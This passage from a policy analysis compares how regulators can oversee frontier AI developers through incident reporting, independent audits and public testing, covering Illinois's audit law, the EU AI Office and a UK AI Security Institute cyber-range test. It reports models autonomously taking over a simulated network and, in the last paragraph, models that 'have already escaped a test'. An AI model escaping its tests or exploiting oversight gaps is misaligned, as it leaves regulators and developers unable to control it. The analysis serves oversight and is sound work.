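Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could find incidents that the company never reported and compare its security and testing with its public promises, which reporting deadlines and external tests of the model cannot do.

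An annual audit comes too late to contain a breach, though. Auditors also tend to depend on the companies they audit for future work. And if a developer can redact the report before it reaches the regulator, as Anthropic redacted METR's, the regulator has to trust the auditor's conclusions without seeing all the evidence. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors would not justify withholding evidence from an authority bound to secrecy, so an audit law should guarantee the regulator an unredacted copy.

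The AI Act contains no general duty to commission audits of this kind. The Code of Practice calls for signatories to involve independent evaluators in some circumstances, and the August questions about external evaluation suggest that the AI Office wants to know how seriously signatories take such evaluation. Meta has not signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, so the Office would have to ask how the company meets the same legal duties by other means.

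#### Direct testing by public institutes

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the models' cyber risk.

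A test like this lets a government check a company's claims about what a model can do, ideally before an incident. It reveals little about how the company stores the weights, whether its test environments are secure or what has already gone wrong in them. At least in 2025, the institute had a large technical staff but no law comparable to the AI Act behind it, so it depended on developers' cooperation. The AI Office has a legal right of access but fewer testers.

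*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. With shared testing, countries would not each have to hire from the same small pool of experts.

| Method | What a regulator learns | What can stay hidden | Medicare breach |
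|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Events that the company has noticed and considers reportable | Unnoticed incidents and those outside the definition | Notice within days, if the definition covered it |
| Outside audit | Internal records, security and compliance with the company's own rules | Events since the last audit, and anything redacted | Discovery up to a year later |
| Public testing | What the model can do | Internal incidents and security | Possible warning that such a model could hack the portal |

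The AI Office could combine these methods without a new law. It could compare incident reports with the answers to its information requests, run its own tests where the two disagree, and ask for the complete reports of evaluators such as METR. It could sensibly start with the developers whose models have already escaped a test, because it can now check their past reports against known events.
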